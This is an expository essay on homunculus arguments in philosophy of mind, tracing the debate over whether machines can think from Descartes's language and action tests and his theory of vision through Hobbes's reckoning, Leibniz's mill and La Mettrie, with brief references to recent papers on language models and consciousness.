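# Homunculus arguments and whether machines can think, from Descartes to the present

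## What a homunculus argument is, and what is being asked about machines

A homunculus argument is an objection to a theory that explains a mental ability by attributing it to an agent inside the person, but leaves the agent's own ability unexplained. "Homunculus" is Latin for "little man". Philosophers have used such arguments against theories of vision and against the idea that the brain follows rules. Since Descartes, in the seventeenth century, these arguments have accompanied a dispute over whether a machine can think.

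The simplest case is sight. Light enters the eye and forms an image on the retina. People naturally explain the rest by saying that nerves carry the image to the brain, where someone looks at it, but this leaves unexplained how that someone sees. If the viewer in the head also has eyes, and an image forms in them, then a smaller viewer has to look at that image, and the smaller viewer needs a viewer too. Descartes warned in 1637 against imagining another pair of eyes inside the brain, but the idea persisted. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem*, a short reference entry, traces it through popular books of the 1920s and 1930s, including children's dictionaries, which showed the brain as a set of offices where little men worked the machinery.

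Hardly anyone defends an explicit homunculus. Usually a theory implies one without stating it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains, if a psychologist holds that people act on representations in their heads, it can seem that an intelligent agent must interpret those representations before they lead to any behaviour, and that agent's skills then need explaining. Rules raise the same difficulty. The rules of chess have no effect until a player reads and applies them, so anyone who thinks the brain works by following rules must explain what reads them.

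The word once had a different use, as the philosopher Carrie Figdor recounts in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*. In the Aristotelian tradition, a homunculus was a tiny preformed human in the embryo, and it was meant to explain how the embryo could grow into an adult. Seventeenth-century supporters of mechanical explanation rejected these homunculi as explaining nothing. Their objection also applies to homunculi in the mind, because in both cases the explanation contains a smaller version of the thing it was meant to explain.

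### The argument in steps

For sight, the argument has four premises.

1. A person sees because an agent inside the person looks at an image.
2. The inner agent has the same ability to see that the person has.
3. Whatever has this ability needs the same kind of explanation: a further agent inside it, distinct from it, that sees.
4. The purpose of the theory is to explain how anything sees at all.

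Premises 1 to 3 produce an endless series of viewers. In a 1999 interview quoted in the Lancaster University entry, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the little man as using "the full powers of human vision", which is premise 2. Without that premise, the series need not continue.

An endless series can be harmless. Every natural number has a successor, which has its own successor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* notes that few people have found this worrying. A regress is vicious when every step needs another of the same kind, so nothing is ever explained. In the encyclopedia's example, Anne has no sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the chain ends, Anne's sugar came from the last lender, who is now a bag short. But if it never ends, Anne has gained a bag without anyone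 losing one, and the chain doesn't explain where the sugar came from.

An example from the philosopher Graham Priest, in the same entry, is closer to the case of the viewers. It describes an endless row of objects, each either active or passive, where an object becomes active only if the next one makes it so. The objects are either all active or all passive, and nothing in the row determines which. If the objects are replaced with viewers, it is consistent for everyone to see because the next viewer sees, but it is also consistent for everyone to be blind.

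Priest and the philosopher Ricki Bliss conclude that such a series can still explain each of its members. Anne has sugar because Breanna gave her some, and for many purposes that is a good answer. But the series cannot explain why there is any sugar in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the first kind of explanation local and the second global, and on this view the same regress can be harmless or vicious depending on which kind someone wants. This is the reason for premise 4. Someone who only wants to know which part of the brain handles an image may be content to hear that it goes to a certain region. A theory of vision has to do more, since the puzzle was how a physical thing could see at all.

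Explaining vision by a homunculus that itself sees fails at the first step, and the infinite regress only makes the failure easy to see. Suppose a theorist stops at the first homunculus and declares that it simply sees. The regress is gone, but vision is no better understood. William Bechtel, a philosopher of science whom Figdor quotes, objects without mentioning infinity that a homunculus with the same capacities as its owner "clearly produces no explanatory gain". A plainer objection is that a finite head has no room for infinitely many viewers. This is true but weaker, because it doesn't apply to a theory with a single homunculus, or one whose viewers take up no space.

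### Ways of denying a premise

Behaviourists reject premise 1, the claim that an inner agent explains what a person does. Behaviourism is the view that to have a mind is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. On this view, believing that one has a dental appointment at two o'clock is a set of tendencies, including turning up at two. Psychologists also use the word for a research programme that explains behaviour by stimuli and learning histories. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had the regress in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he reasoned that thinking and classifying are themselves behaviour, only hidden, so explaining outward behaviour by them leaves behaviour unexplained, and the explanation has to end in the environment.

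This avoids the homunculus but has a serious flaw, because what people do depends on how they understand their surroundings. Someone who has often been rewarded for pointing at ice cream will not point at it if they don't recognise it as ice cream. It seems that something inside the person has to represent the ice cream, which again raises the question of who reads the representation.

Another response is to reject premise 2 and hold that the inner agents are less capable than the person. This response usually draws on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. In a deliberately simple version, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce distress, a wish for it to stop, and wincing. Martians with silicon insides could be in pain if something in them played that role. Functionalism alone does not get rid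 of the homunculus, because describing a state's role does not explain how the parts carry it out. Its defenders add that each part can do a simpler job than the whole, and that the parts can be divided in turn until they need no intelligence. Philosophers call this procedure discharging the homunculus.

A dualist can reject premise 3, that the inner viewer needs a further viewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) defines dualism as the theory that mind and body are "in some fundamental sense, different kinds of things". If the viewer is an immaterial soul, and souls do not see by means of inner images, the series stops at the soul. This reply is logically sound, but it treats the soul's ability to see as a basic, unexplained fact, and so leaves unanswered premise 4, the demand to know how anything sees. Some dualists will accept that, though it is not much use to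 someone studying vision.

Figdor's objection, which is less familiar, also bears on premise 3. Scientists often find the same capacity in a whole and in its parts, and this isn't a problem. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. Figdor also borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober: planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms rotate. The nuclei's rotation helps explain why a planet rotates, but not what rotation is as a type of activity. Sober thinks homunculus explanations seem empty because people slide from the particular case to the type. This distinction is close to the one between local and global explanation. People understand rotation at every scale because they know it from spinning tops and physicists have equations that define what counts as rotating. Figdor thinks mathematical models of decision-making are beginning to do the same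 for psychology.

If Figdor is right, crediting a part with an ability of the whole is a mistake only when there is no other account of that ability. The homunculus argument then covers fewer cases, but it still applies to the story of the viewer in the head, which gives no other account of seeing. The philosopher Anthony Kenny's "homunculus fallacy" of 1971 is a separate objection, that words for whole human beings do not fit things insufficiently like them. This objection can hold even if there is no regress.

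### Inner agents in people and in machines

Critics who make a homunculus argument against a theory of the human mind object that the theory contains an agent it should do without, while critics of machine thinking object that the machine lacks an agent it ought to have. Some say that nobody is inside the machine, only parts that act on other parts. Others grant that there is understanding somewhere, but attribute it to the engineer who wrote the program, someone who carries out its steps, or the user who reads the result. For example, when a calculator displays "12", the shopkeeper takes this to be a price, and the calculator does not.

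*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a recent version of the argument, against the idea that the right computation would be enough for consciousness. The paper argues that physical processes are continuous, and that they amount to a computation with symbols only once an "active, experiencing cognitive agent" has divided them into a finite set of meaningful states. It therefore calls computation a "mapmaker-dependent" description of a physical process. On this view, a computer computes only relative to someone who already has experience.

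*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) answers such worries by separating the interpretation of a computation from its implementation. An engineer may label a high voltage 1 or 0, and may read the output as a chess move or a tax bill, but these choices do not change which voltages cause which others. The paper concedes that if any mapping were allowed, any physical system would count as performing any computation, and whether a thing was conscious would depend on the observer. It therefore requires that whatever matters for consciousness be due to the system's own organisation. The paper's requirements do not by themselves identify which kinds of organisation matter.

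The two uses of inner agents are hard to reconcile. If a little man inside the head explains nothing about people, then people think without one, and the lack of one cannot be what stops a machine from thinking. A careful objector will say that the machine lacks a feature of the whole person rather than a little man, such as having experiences, or having thoughts whose meaning does not come from anyone else. That is a better objection, but the objector must then say what this feature is and why a machine could not have it.

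The mapmaker raises a similar difficulty. If the mapmaker is a physical creature, its brain is as continuous as everything else. If its thoughts have content only because another mapmaker describes them, the regress begins again. So its thoughts must have content without another mapmaker, which means that some physical systems have meaningful states of their own. The dispute is then over which systems do.

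### Three questions about machines

"Can a machine think?" may be a question about whether a machine can act intelligently, for example by holding a conversation or proving a theorem. It may instead be about whether the machine understands anything or has thoughts about anything, or about whether it is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. People often confuse these questions, and evidence about one may not bear on the others.

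Intelligent action is the easiest to investigate, since an observer can set tasks and watch, but the answer may not be a plain yes or no. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the intelligence of current AI systems as "jagged", with superhuman ability in some respects and the most basic failures in others.

Understanding is harder, because it involves what philosophers call intentionality, the power of minds and mental states to be about things, as a belief about rain is about rain. Intentionality is not specially connected with intending to do something; hopes and memories have it as much as plans do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* credits Franz Brentano with bringing the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. He held that all mental states, and nothing else, have intentionality. Words and pictures are an awkward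 case for this view because they are about things too, but the word "dog" is about dogs because speakers use it to talk about dogs. The question about a machine that writes sensibly about dogs is whether any of its states are about dogs in their own right or only in the borrowed way that words are.

According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, people who disagree over whether AI systems understand often differ more about the criteria for understanding than about the evidence. The paper adds, rightly, that clarifying the concepts will not settle the matter alone. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) finds errors on both sides. Some people take fluent and wide-ranging performance by a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text, as proof of humanlike understanding or feeling. Others think that predicting the next word proves a model has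 no access to meaning. The paper concludes that current models have substantial "functional understanding" within limited domains but lack what "experiential understanding" would need, such as a body and a stable internal state. This conclusion is reasonable, but the term "experiential understanding" makes consciousness part of the definition of understanding, which a functionalist need not accept.

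How much these questions differ depends on one's theory of mind. A behaviourist holds that a machine thinks if it acts intelligently in enough situations, and that no further question remains. The standard objection is that a skilled actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any. A functionalist asks what produces the behaviour, since two machines might give identical answers by very different means. A dualist may hold that neither behaviour nor inner workings settle whether a machine has a mind.

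Consciousness can also mean different things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models that act as agents, follows the philosopher Ned Block in using "access consciousness" to mean the availability of information for reasoning and the control of action. A machine might have that and still feel nothing. The survey uses "sentience" to mean experience that is good or bad for whoever has it, such as pleasure or suffering. It also warns against reading too much into ordinary talk. We can say that a thermostat turns on the heating when it finds the room too cold, and predict its behavior perfectly well, without crediting it with any inner life. Homunculus arguments mostly concern intelligent action and understanding, so the rest of this report focuses on those and discusses consciousness where an argument about understanding depends on it.

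## Descartes, 1637: two tests for a machine, and no eyes inside the brain

René Descartes took up both disputes in 1637. In the *Discourse on Method*, he argued that no machine could talk and act as people do. In the *Optics*, published with it, he denied that people see by looking at a picture in the brain. Both works rely on the same division between a body that works like a machine and a soul that thinks.

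### Animals as machines

In Part V of *A Discourse on Method*, Descartes summarises a treatise he had held back from publication. In it he imagined that God had made a human body from ordinary matter and put no soul in it. He argued that such a body could do everything that people do without thinking. The heart would beat as inevitably as a clock moves under its weights and wheels. The blood would give off "animal spirits", a very fine kind of matter, which would run through the nerves and work the muscles.

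Much of Descartes's physiology is wrong (he thought the heart worked by heating the blood until it expanded), but his general claim doesn't depend on it. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), he gives a simple example of what a body does unaided. If a friend thrusts a hand at our eyes, we blink, even though we know the friend won't hit us and we want to keep our eyes open.

Such a machine could even learn a little. Michael Wheeler points out in *God's Machines* (2008) that Descartes thought the flow of spirits could alter the brain and so change how the body responded later. Lex Newman, in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine* (2001), quotes a 1630 letter in which Descartes reckons that a dog whipped five or six times to the sound of a violin would howl and run away when it next heard one.

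Descartes concluded that if a machine had the organs and outward shape of an ape, nobody could tell it from a real ape. He thought everything an ape does can follow from the arrangement of its parts, so the ape is already a machine, though a far better one than any human craftsman could build. University philosophers then held that animals had a "sensitive soul", which let them perceive. Newman reconstructs Descartes's reply as the argument from economy that if mechanism accounts for what animals do, sensitive souls explain nothing and a theory should leave them out. The theologian Antoine Arnauld found it incredible that light from a wolf could enter a sheep's eyes and set the sheep running without the help of any soul.

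Economy is a reason to prefer the simpler theory, but it doesn't prove that an ape feels nothing, since the ape might have feelings that don't affect its behaviour. Commentators still disagree about whether Descartes denied that animals have feelings. Newman thinks he did, and John Cottingham thinks he did not.

### The language test and the action test

Descartes thought a machine in human shape would be easier to detect, and he proposed two tests. The philosopher Keith Gunderson named them the language test and the action test in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, and Machines* (1964).

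Descartes could easily imagine a machine that uttered words to suit the occasion, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. He could not imagine one that arranged its words in enough different ways to respond "to the meaning of all that might be said in its presence" (in the translation given in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*), though even the dullest people can do this. One good reply therefore proves little, since an inventor may have prepared it. The questioner has to keep going and change the subject, much as in the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

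Vocal organs are neither sufficient nor necessary for language. Magpies and parrots pronounce words but do not show that they understand them, while people who are born deaf and cannot speak invent signs. Descartes later added, in a letter of 1646 that Newman quotes, that real speech must be about something other than the speaker's passions. A magpie will learn to say good-day to its mistress if she always rewards it with a titbit, but the word expresses only its hope of food.

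The action test covers everything else that people do. Descartes allowed that a machine might do many things as well as a person, or better. A clock made only of wheels and weights measures time more accurately than anyone can. But the machine would fail at other things, and its failures would show that it was acting from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. He reasoned in the same way that if an animal's superior skill came from reason, the animal would have more reason than people and would beat them at everything.

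This inference is too hasty, because people are also brilliant at one thing and hopeless at another, and nobody concludes that a chess master who can't cook has no mind. Descartes needs failures of a kind that a creature with any reason at all would avoid. Newman gives a good modern example, the *Sphex* wasp, which paralyses a cricket as food for its young. The wasp leaves the cricket at the mouth of its burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again, and one wasp did this forty times.

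### Why a machine could not have enough parts

Descartes gave a reason for expecting machines to fail, and it can be set out in steps.

1. Reason is a "universal instrument", which people can use in every kind of situation.
2. A machine has no such instrument, because each of its parts needs a particular arrangement for each particular action.
3. So a machine could match a person in all the affairs of life only if it had a suitable part for every action that life calls for.
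4. No machine could, in practice, hold that many parts.
5. Any machine will therefore fail sooner or later where a person would cope.

Descartes offers this argument only for the action test. Wheeler thinks it also supports the language test, since conversation is one of the many things people can adapt to any situation. This is plausible, and conversation shows how quickly the number of parts would grow. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10<sup>30</sup> strings of ten words. Nearly all are gibberish, but if one in a trillion made sense, the inventor would still have to prepare for 10<sup>18</sup> remarks.

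In step 4, Descartes calls such a machine "morally impossible". Wheeler follows Cottingham in taking this to mean impossible for all practical purposes. Descartes uses "morally" in a similar way in his *Principles of Philosophy*, where a thing is morally certain if people can rely on it in ordinary life, even though it could conceivably be false. Unlike a round square, a machine with a part for every occasion involves no contradiction, but it would need a hopeless number of parts. Newman observes that God could surely build it. Wheeler calls Descartes's claim an empirical bet, which later science might show that he had lost.

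A bet of this kind cannot support Descartes's further conclusion that the rational soul could not have come from matter and that God must have created it specially. If a big enough machine could in principle do whatever people do, then people's behaviour doesn't show that they have an immaterial soul, and Descartes needs other arguments for that.

Descartes's wording is also stronger in the language test, where he says one cannot even conceive of a machine that talks as people do. Newman takes this to be about how the words are produced. On his reading, a machine might talk impressively, but it has no thoughts, so it cannot use words to express them. The claim then follows from what Descartes means by a machine, and no conversation could confirm or refute it.

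The general-purpose computer puts step 2 in doubt. The same processor can play chess and work out a payroll because the arrangement that suits it to each task is a stored program, which can change while the parts stay the same. Wheeler mentions the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that planned how to reach a goal by reducing the difference between the goal and the current state. A defender of Descartes could answer that programs are just a new kind of part, and that a computer needs a separate one for each task. That answer works only if no single program can handle an open-ended range of tasks.

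In 2008 Wheeler thought that none could. His reason was the frame problem, the difficulty of finding the few things a system knows that matter to what it is doing now. In an example he takes from Daniel Dennett, a robot has to fetch its power source from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon holding the power source but overlooks that the bomb is on the wagon too. An improved robot never moves, because it is busy checking every side effect of every plan. Rules for selecting what is relevant don't solve the problem, because the robot then needs more rules to decide which of those are relevant, and so on. This regress resembles that of the inner viewers, since each selection needs an earlier one of the same kind.

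Wheeler's verdict is out of date, because language models now give appropriate replies to most of what people say to them without having a separate part for each remark.

Newman argues that Descartes meant his tests to work in one direction only, so that failure shows something is a machine but passing doesn't establish reason. This reading fits the action test, where all the evidence Descartes describes is evidence of failure, better than it fits the language test. In the 1646 letter, Descartes says that no outward action can show that a body contains a thinking soul, except for words or other signs that concern particular topics and express no passion. Newman considers the passage too short and unclear to settle the question, but its plain meaning is that speech can prove the presence of a mind. If Descartes met a machine that talked well, he would then have to either grant that it had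 a mind or give up that claim.

Scholars also disagree about what the action test measures. According to Gerald Erion's *The Cartesian Test for Automatism* (2001), the traditional interpretation is that it tests whether an agent acts on principles. Erion thinks it tests common sense and is harder than Turing's test. A program that applied the principles of tax law correctly, but had no idea what to do about a spilt drink, might pass on the traditional interpretation and would fail on Erion's. Descartes's text gives some support to each, since he mentions both acting from knowledge and coping with all the occurrences of life. But he tells the observer to look for general competence and treats knowledge as something to infer, so Erion's interpretation seems closer to the test Descartes describes. Newman says that animals should only be expected to perform actions their bodies allow, and by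 the same reasoning a program without hands should not fail for being unable to wipe up the drink.

### A picture in the brain that nobody looks at

Descartes thought that the soul did the seeing as well as the reasoning. In the *Optics*, translated in *The Philosophical Writings of Descartes*, he describes replacing the membrane at the back of a dead animal's eye with a white body and looking at the picture that forms there. He says that a picture forms in the same way in a living eye and passes into the brain, where it still somewhat resembles the objects outside. But he warns against supposing that the picture makes us see by resembling the objects, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain" to view it.

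His alternative is that motions in the brain act directly on the soul and cause it to have sensations. The force of the motions where the optic nerve begins produces the sensation of light, and the manner of those motions produces the sensation of colour. Nature has fixed which motion causes which sensation, and a sensation need not resemble the motion that causes it. A blow to the eye makes people see sparks in the dark, even though no picture of a spark has entered the eye for anyone to look at. The blow shakes the optic nerve as a bright light would, and the same blow to the ear might make them hear a sound.

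This theory also accounts for some facts that are hard to explain with an inner viewer. The picture in the eye is upside down, but the world looks the right way up. Descartes compares this to a blind man who feels his way with two crossed sticks and finds an object on his right with his left hand. The man still knows where the object is because he judges by how his hands are placed. Similarly, the soul learns where things are from the state of the nerves, without inspecting an image. Circles and squares also usually form ovals and rhombuses in the eye, yet people see circles and squares.

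### Whether the soul is a viewer at the pineal gland

Many readers think that Descartes reintroduced the inner viewer he had rejected. He held that the soul carries out its functions mainly in the pineal gland, a small gland in the middle of the brain. He chose it because it was the only part of the brain he could find that did not come in two halves. People see one thing with two eyes, so he thought the two impressions must join somewhere before they reach the soul. *Through the Eyes of Descartes* recounts Dennett's version of the charge, the "Cartesian theatre", in which a little spectator watches an inner screen.

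The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland* cites the passage about eyes in the brain as a sign that Descartes tried to avoid this mistake. But it also quotes passages where he seems to make it. In his *Treatise of Man*, written before 1637, he describes figures on the surface of the gland as the images that the soul "will consider directly". In a letter of 1640, he says that the impressions from both eyes unite before the soul considers them. Even in the *Optics*, he says that people can judge distance by a mental act much like the reasoning of a surveyor who sights a place from two points. If the soul does this, it does more than receive a push from the brain. In *Descartes on Perceptual Cognition*, John Sutton summarises the textbook view that the soul has to infer the outside world from the scraps of information that reach the gland.

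Peter Slezak, in *Spectator in the Cartesian Theater*, argues that Descartes did not make the homunculus mistake and had diagnosed it himself. People fail to notice that a theory of the mind is incomplete because they unknowingly use their own minds to fill in the missing part, and so become the spectators. Some of Descartes's later wording supports this defence. In *The Passions of the Soul*, the images from the two eyes form a single image on the gland, which "acts directly on the soul" and makes it see. He also says there that the soul belongs to the whole body rather than to any one part, and in the *Discourse* he had denied that it is lodged in the body merely like a pilot in a ship.

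Descartes can answer the charge of an endless series of viewers with the dualist's reply that the series stops at the soul. "Consider" is a careless choice of word if the theory in the *Optics* is right, but it does not start a regress.

Like any dualist who replies in this way, Descartes leaves the soul's own sight unexplained. He writes that "it is the soul which sees, and not the eye", but doesn't say how the soul sees. His account of memory is worse. When someone tries to remember a thing, the soul makes the gland lean this way and that until the spirits find the pores that the thing once made easier to open. The soul then recognises the thing it was looking for. But to recognise it, the soul must already remember something about it.

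Descartes's appeal to reason as a universal instrument has a similar weakness. He explains how people act sensibly in every kind of situation by saying that they have an instrument that works in every kind of situation. He proposed mechanisms, however mistaken, for blinking and digestion, but none for reason. When critics asked how an immaterial soul could move a body at all, he replied in 1646 that an answer would require an account of how the two are united, which he had not yet given.

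## Hobbes, Leibniz and La Mettrie: whether moving parts could think, 1651 to 1836

Descartes had offered no mechanism for reason. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) tried to say what such a mechanism would do. He was a materialist, who held that people, including their minds, consist entirely of matter, and he thought reasoning was a kind of arithmetic. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz liked the idea of reasoning as arithmetic but denied that anything made of moving parts could think.

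### Reasoning as reckoning

Hobbes begins *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing a living body to clockwork. He calls the heart a spring and sees no reason to deny that automata have an artificial life. In chapter 5 he says reason is "nothing but Reckoning" (Toronto Metropolitan University's *Part I*), by which he means adding and subtracting. In his account, people add two names to make a statement, and two statements to make a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion.

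The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* gives some of his examples from a later book, *De Corpore* (1655). Adding the ideas of a four-sided figure, an equal-sided figure and a right-angled figure makes the idea of a square. Adding "snow" and "white" makes "snow is white". In Hobbes's example of a syllogism, adding "every man is an animal" and "every animal is a body" makes "every man is a body". The reasoner joins the subject of the first premise to the predicate of the second, and the shared term "animal" drops out. Subtraction reverses this, so taking "every man is an animal" from the conclusion leaves "every animal is a body".

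Hobbes's comparison of reasoning with arithmetic is loose. Five from twelve always leaves seven, but the remainder of a syllogism is only the premise that the argument needs, and it may be false. Addition can go wrong too. Hobbes himself calls it defective to argue that some man is a quadruped because every man is an animal and some animal is a quadruped, yet this argument joins the subject of one premise to the predicate of the other, just as a valid syllogism does. The sums therefore need rules, and he doesn't explain what in the head applies them. He also insists that reasoning must begin from settled definitions, so the names must already mean something before the reckoning starts. He compares someone who neglects this to the head of a household who adds up the bills without looking at what he is paying for.

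Hobbes's idea was promising because adding takes no intelligence. In the 1640s, Blaise Pascal had built a calculating machine whose wheels added numbers and carried the tens. If reasoning were a long series of steps like these, no inner reasoner would have to perform them. But Hobbes was writing about people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it over-dramatic to say that he launched artificial intelligence.

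In 1666 Leibniz agreed with Hobbes that everything the mind does is computation, and suggested that "is" and "is not" work like plus and minus. He later built a calculating machine. So when he objected to the idea of thinking machines, it was not because he thought reasoning was too subtle for a machine.

### Leibniz's mill

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz asks the reader to imagine a machine whose structure makes it think, sense and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that push one another" and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine.

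"Simple" here means having no parts. Leibniz thought that the world ultimately consists of simple substances, which he called monads, and that souls are among them. Tim Crane explains in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness* that Leibniz's term "perception" means something close to what philosophers now call thought or intentionality. A perception need not be conscious, and Leibniz has a separate word, "apperception", for consciousness.

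The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A machine has by nature only those properties that the sizes, shapes and motions of its parts can explain.
2. Sizes, shapes and motions cannot explain perception.
3. So no machine perceives by nature.

In *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, Paul Lodge (2014) points out that the mill adds no premise. It only makes vivid what a mechanical explanation can appeal to. Most of Leibniz's opponents would have granted premise 1. John Locke accepted it for what matter does naturally, but thought God might have given some matter an extra power to think. Premise 2 is harder to defend, and Leibniz gives so little support for it in section 17 that scholars have looked for his reasons in his other works.

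### Why Leibniz thought that parts could not perceive

One reason Leibniz gave for denying that machines could perceive was that perception requires a thing without parts. In a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, he used his mill argument against John Toland, who believed that matter could become able to think just as it can become round. Leibniz wrote that even with sharper eyes, we would no more find the origin of perception in the smallest parts of a body than in the wheels of a watch. He added that nothing visible comes closer to thought than an image in a mirror, and that traces in the brain could be no more accurate, but a mirror perceives nothing.

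Stewart Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* (2012), uses the same letter's definition of perception, "the expression of a multitude in a unity", to explain what the mirror lacks. One thing expresses another if the two correspond in an orderly way, as a map corresponds to a city. A mirror can express things in this sense, and perhaps a brain can too. But both have parts, so neither is a unity in Leibniz's sense, and neither perceives. Like Descartes, Leibniz denies that having an accurate picture in the brain is the same as seeing.

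Lodge thinks this reasoning probably lies behind section 17 as well. Leibniz defines perception in the same way in section 14, and section 17 contrasts the simple substance with "the composite". Duncan objects that sections 16 and 17 are meant to support the definition, so they cannot assume it. Lodge replies that Leibniz has already argued, by section 13, that every simple substance contains a multitude, and then merely identifies this with perception. The text allows either interpretation. But as Duncan says, no materialist would accept the definition, so an argument that rests on it could not persuade Toland, though it could explain to Leibniz's followers why Toland was wrong.

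Duncan finds a more persuasive argument in the *New Essays*, Leibniz's reply to Locke, and takes section 17 to repeat it. Leibniz held that God does not give things qualities haphazardly, so a creature with enough insight could understand whatever happens naturally. He argued that nobody can conceive how sizes, shapes and motions would combine to produce something that thinks, so matter does not think by nature. Locke's suggestion that God adds the power to think would explain an everyday fact by a miracle.

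Leibniz's argument is weakest where it moves from what people cannot conceive to what no creature could conceive. He knew the danger. In another reply to Bayle in 1702, which Lodge quotes, he says that being unable to conceive a thing doesn't prove it impossible unless one can show where it conflicts with reason. Yet shortly before the mill passage in the *New Essays*, he uses the same form of argument against Newton's account of gravity. Nobody could explain mechanically how matter attracts other matter, so he concluded that matter has no such power by nature. Newton turned out to be right. Duncan notes that Leibniz could be wrong about gravity and still right about the mind, but the mistake shows how hard it is to judge reliably that something is inexplicable.

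Leibniz also argued from activity. Matter, as the mechanists described it, is passive, because it moves only when something pushes it. Perceiving is something a perceiver does, and no arrangement of passive parts, however complicated, will add up to an action. Leibniz says this most clearly in "On the Souls of Men and Beasts", where he applies it to "any mill or clock", and Lodge also finds it in a draft letter of 1702 to Queen Sophie Charlotte and in Book 4 of the *New Essays*. Marleen Rozemond (2019), in *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think*, holds that the mill argument as a whole depends on activity, and not on simplicity or the unity of consciousness. She is convincing about the texts in which Leibniz says so, but in section 17 he mentions action only after reaching his conclusion. This version is also the least convincing today, because physicists no longer think of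 matter as inert stuff that only passes on pushes.

### Looking for thought among the parts

The visitor's failure to see thought inside the mill does not show that there is none, though many readers take this simpler argument from the passage. Leibniz asks us to suppose that the machine does think and that it keeps its structure as it grows. If so, thinking is going on around the visitor, who has not recognised it. Crane remarks that on the mechanist's view, parts that push one another are exactly what explains perception, so it begs the question to list the parts and then say that the explanation is missing.

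Crane borrows an analogy from the philosopher John Searle. Someone small enough to walk around inside a water molecule would find nothing wet, but water is wet. A calculating machine like Pascal's is closer to Leibniz's case. Inside an enlarged one, the visitor would see numbered wheels turning, none of them adding. But if the visitor noticed that each full turn of one wheel moves the next wheel on by one place, they could work out that the machine adds.

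Leibniz could fairly reply that he wanted an explanation of thought, not a glimpse of it. Someone who knew enough about the parts could deduce that water is wet and that the machine adds. He needs to show that perception could never be deduced in this way. He has no good reason to say the same of anything a machine does, such as calculating, and he didn't really try. He told Bayle that a machine could produce "the most wonderful things in the world", and denied only that it could perceive them. Descartes had expected that we could tell a machine from a person by its conversation. Leibniz's argument doesn't imply this, so a machine that talks well does not refute it.

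The visitor to Leibniz's mill is also wrong to look for a part that perceives, because such a part would be a homunculus. We should hope to find only parts that push one another, provided that their pushing can account for the thinking. Leibniz instead proposes a soul that has no parts and perceives by its nature. Like the dualist's soul, it stops the regress but leaves perception unexplained.

Conscious experience is a harder case. Someone who knew all about the parts of water or the calculating machine could see why the whole must behave as it does. It is much less clear that someone who knew every movement in a brain could work out what a toothache feels like, or that it feels like anything. The philosopher Joseph Levine named this difficulty the explanatory gap in 1983. The mill illustrates it well, though Crane is right that it is not Leibniz's own argument, since Leibniz was concerned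 with perceptions whether or not they were conscious.

Margaret Wilson, whose interpretation of section 17 Lodge and Duncan both reject, thought Leibniz was concerned with how several sensations belong to one consciousness. Her example was someone who sees green and smells cabbage in a single experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* defends a similar interpretation, citing passages in which Leibniz says that the "I" in us is a true unity, which no artificial machine could have. Whatever Leibniz meant, a theory that puts sight in one part of the brain and smell in another still has to explain why the person has one experience rather than two.

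Neither difficulty shows that matter cannot be conscious. Gravity is a reason to avoid that conclusion, because matter turned out to have a power that nobody could explain in the terms Leibniz allowed. Both difficulties also apply to people as much as to machines. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see cells affecting other cells but would not see a toothache. Leibniz accepted this and denied that brains perceive. Anyone who thinks that brains do perceive needs another reason to deny that computers can.

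### La Mettrie's evidence that people are machines

Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, took the opposite view in *Man a Machine*, which he published anonymously in Leiden at the end of 1747 with the date 1748 on its title page. He praised Descartes for showing that animals are machines, and held that people are machines too. He gave little weight to arguments about what matter could or couldn't do in principle, and thought it better to ask doctors, who had seen how changes in the body affect the mind.

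La Mettrie's first evidence was illness. A fever can make a clever person rave, and recovery makes him clever again. A paralysed patient asks whether his leg is in the bed, and a soldier believes he still has his amputated arm. Drugs such as wine and coffee also alter the mind, each in its own way. Opium even changes what a person wants, so that someone who meant to stay up and enjoy the evening goes to bed.

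La Mettrie also compared the brains of different animals. He reported that people have the largest and most folded brains in proportion to their bodies, with apes, beavers, elephants and dogs below them, and that intelligence follows roughly the same order. Since apes are built so much like people, he thought a good teacher might train a young one to use language by the methods then used with deaf pupils. He saw language, which Descartes had treated as a sign of the soul, as a skill that depends on the right organs and enough instruction. Jacques de Vaucanson had recently built a mechanical flute player and duck, and La Mettrie wrote that a talking machine should no longer seem impossible.

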